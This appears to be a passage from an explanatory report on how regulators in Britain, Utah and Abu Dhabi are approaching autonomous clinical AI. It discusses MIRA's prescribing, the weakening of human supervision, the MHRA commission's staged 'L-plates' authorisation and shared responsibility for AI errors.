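If doctors are to remain responsible, they also need time to check the system's orders. MIRA wrote about eight prescriptions per patient in the safety review, and typically ordered roughly 20 blood tests. Topol reports that only one of the 468 prescriptions failed on indication or safety, so a doctor who approved every order would meet such a failure about once in 56 patients. People find it hard to stay alert for rare errors, so supervision gets harder as the system becomes more reliable, and a tired doctor might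 approve the dangerous order along with the rest.

ai@cam, the University of Cambridge's AI programme, made a similar argument in *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026). It warned that keeping a "human in the loop" can become superficial, with a person nominally responsible for a decision the system has in practice already made. It recommended protecting the points at which people exercise judgement, for example by limiting the actions AI can take. A hospital using MIRA might require doctors to write down a diagnosis before seeing MIRA's, and let the system order blood tests but not operations.

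### What regulators have said since

Britain's medicines and devices regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), set up the commission in ai@cam's title in September 2025 as an independent advisory body. According to the MHRA's *National AI Commission 3rd meeting public minutes*, the commissioners agreed in December 2025 that regulation should prepare now for future systems that may be as capable as health professionals in many domains, so that the health service can deploy them quickly and safely.

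Five days after the *Nature* studies appeared, HSJ, a British magazine for health managers, published *Judge advanced AI systems like doctors, says government review* (2026). It reports the commission's advice that AI agents should progress much as human professionals do, showing what they can do over time before they take on riskier work. The commissioners also welcomed a proposal to base rules on how autonomous an agent is, but wanted further work on what other factors should count. That request seems wise, because autonomy alone is a poor guide to danger. An agent that renews skin cream prescriptions without supervision may be safer than one that proposes cancer treatment to a busy doctor.

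The final recommendations followed on 10 September. The MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) describes staged authorisation, which the commission compares to a learner driver's L-plates. Hospitals would first use a new model under close supervision and within tight limits, and the regulator would grant fuller authorisation once the model had proved safe in practice. MIRA might begin by drafting drug lists and later order routine blood tests by itself.

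The comparison to learner drivers, who eventually drive alone, raises the question of whether fuller authorisation would mean less supervision for AI systems, but the MHRA press release does not specify this. The commission's deputy chair, Henrietta Hughes, said patients want AI that "supports rather than replaces clinicians" and that the recommendations deliver this. In workshops with 78 members of the public, accuracy was the top priority and human oversight a critical condition. These could conflict if an AI system turned out to be more accurate without a doctor than with one.

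The commission also differs from Kather on responsibility. It wants manufacturers, healthcare providers, professionals and regulators to share it, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. Contracts between manufacturers and providers should set out who controls which risks, so that frontline staff are not "left carrying the full weight" after a hospital starts using a product. This is fairer than leaving ultimate responsibility with physicians alone, because a doctor can reasonably answer for approving an obviously wrong dose but not for a software update that made the system worse.

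The British government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, as the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026) records. It has committed only to exploring staged authorisation, according to Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026), so there is not yet a route to autonomous use. The MHRA promised draft guidance by December on managing changes to AI devices and plans to consult next year on how to classify them.

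A programme for automated prescription refills began in Utah early in 2026 and made many American doctors wary, according to The Star's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). In October, TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026) reported that the state would also let AI examine patients and prescribe drugs without direct human oversight. This second programme lasts one year and covers only mild-to-moderate acne.

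Abu Dhabi has also published a framework with formal routes for authorising AI systems that perform clinical tasks directly, according to *Abu Dhabi Regulates Autonomous Clinical AI Deployment* (Yesil, 2026). *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the American Medical Association, which represents doctors and does not regulate AI, wants agentic systems to be given clinical authority only when evidence supports it.

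*What Would It Take For AI To Prescribe Medications Without Human Supervision?* (Mesko, 2026) reports an informal LinkedIn poll in which Mesko asked when the US Food and Drug Administration might allow AI to prescribe without human intervention. Of 348 respondents, 36% answered never and 34% expected it within two to five years. Mesko, a physician who writes about medical technology, thinks AI should have as much autonomy as the evidence and safeguards justify.

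Utah's acne programme already makes it hard to argue that AI will always prescribe under direct supervision. It could also produce useful evidence if the state publishes how often the system prescribes the wrong drug or misses a more serious skin disease. But good results with acne would be weak support for letting MIRA run an emergency visit, where a missed diagnosis can kill a patient within hours.
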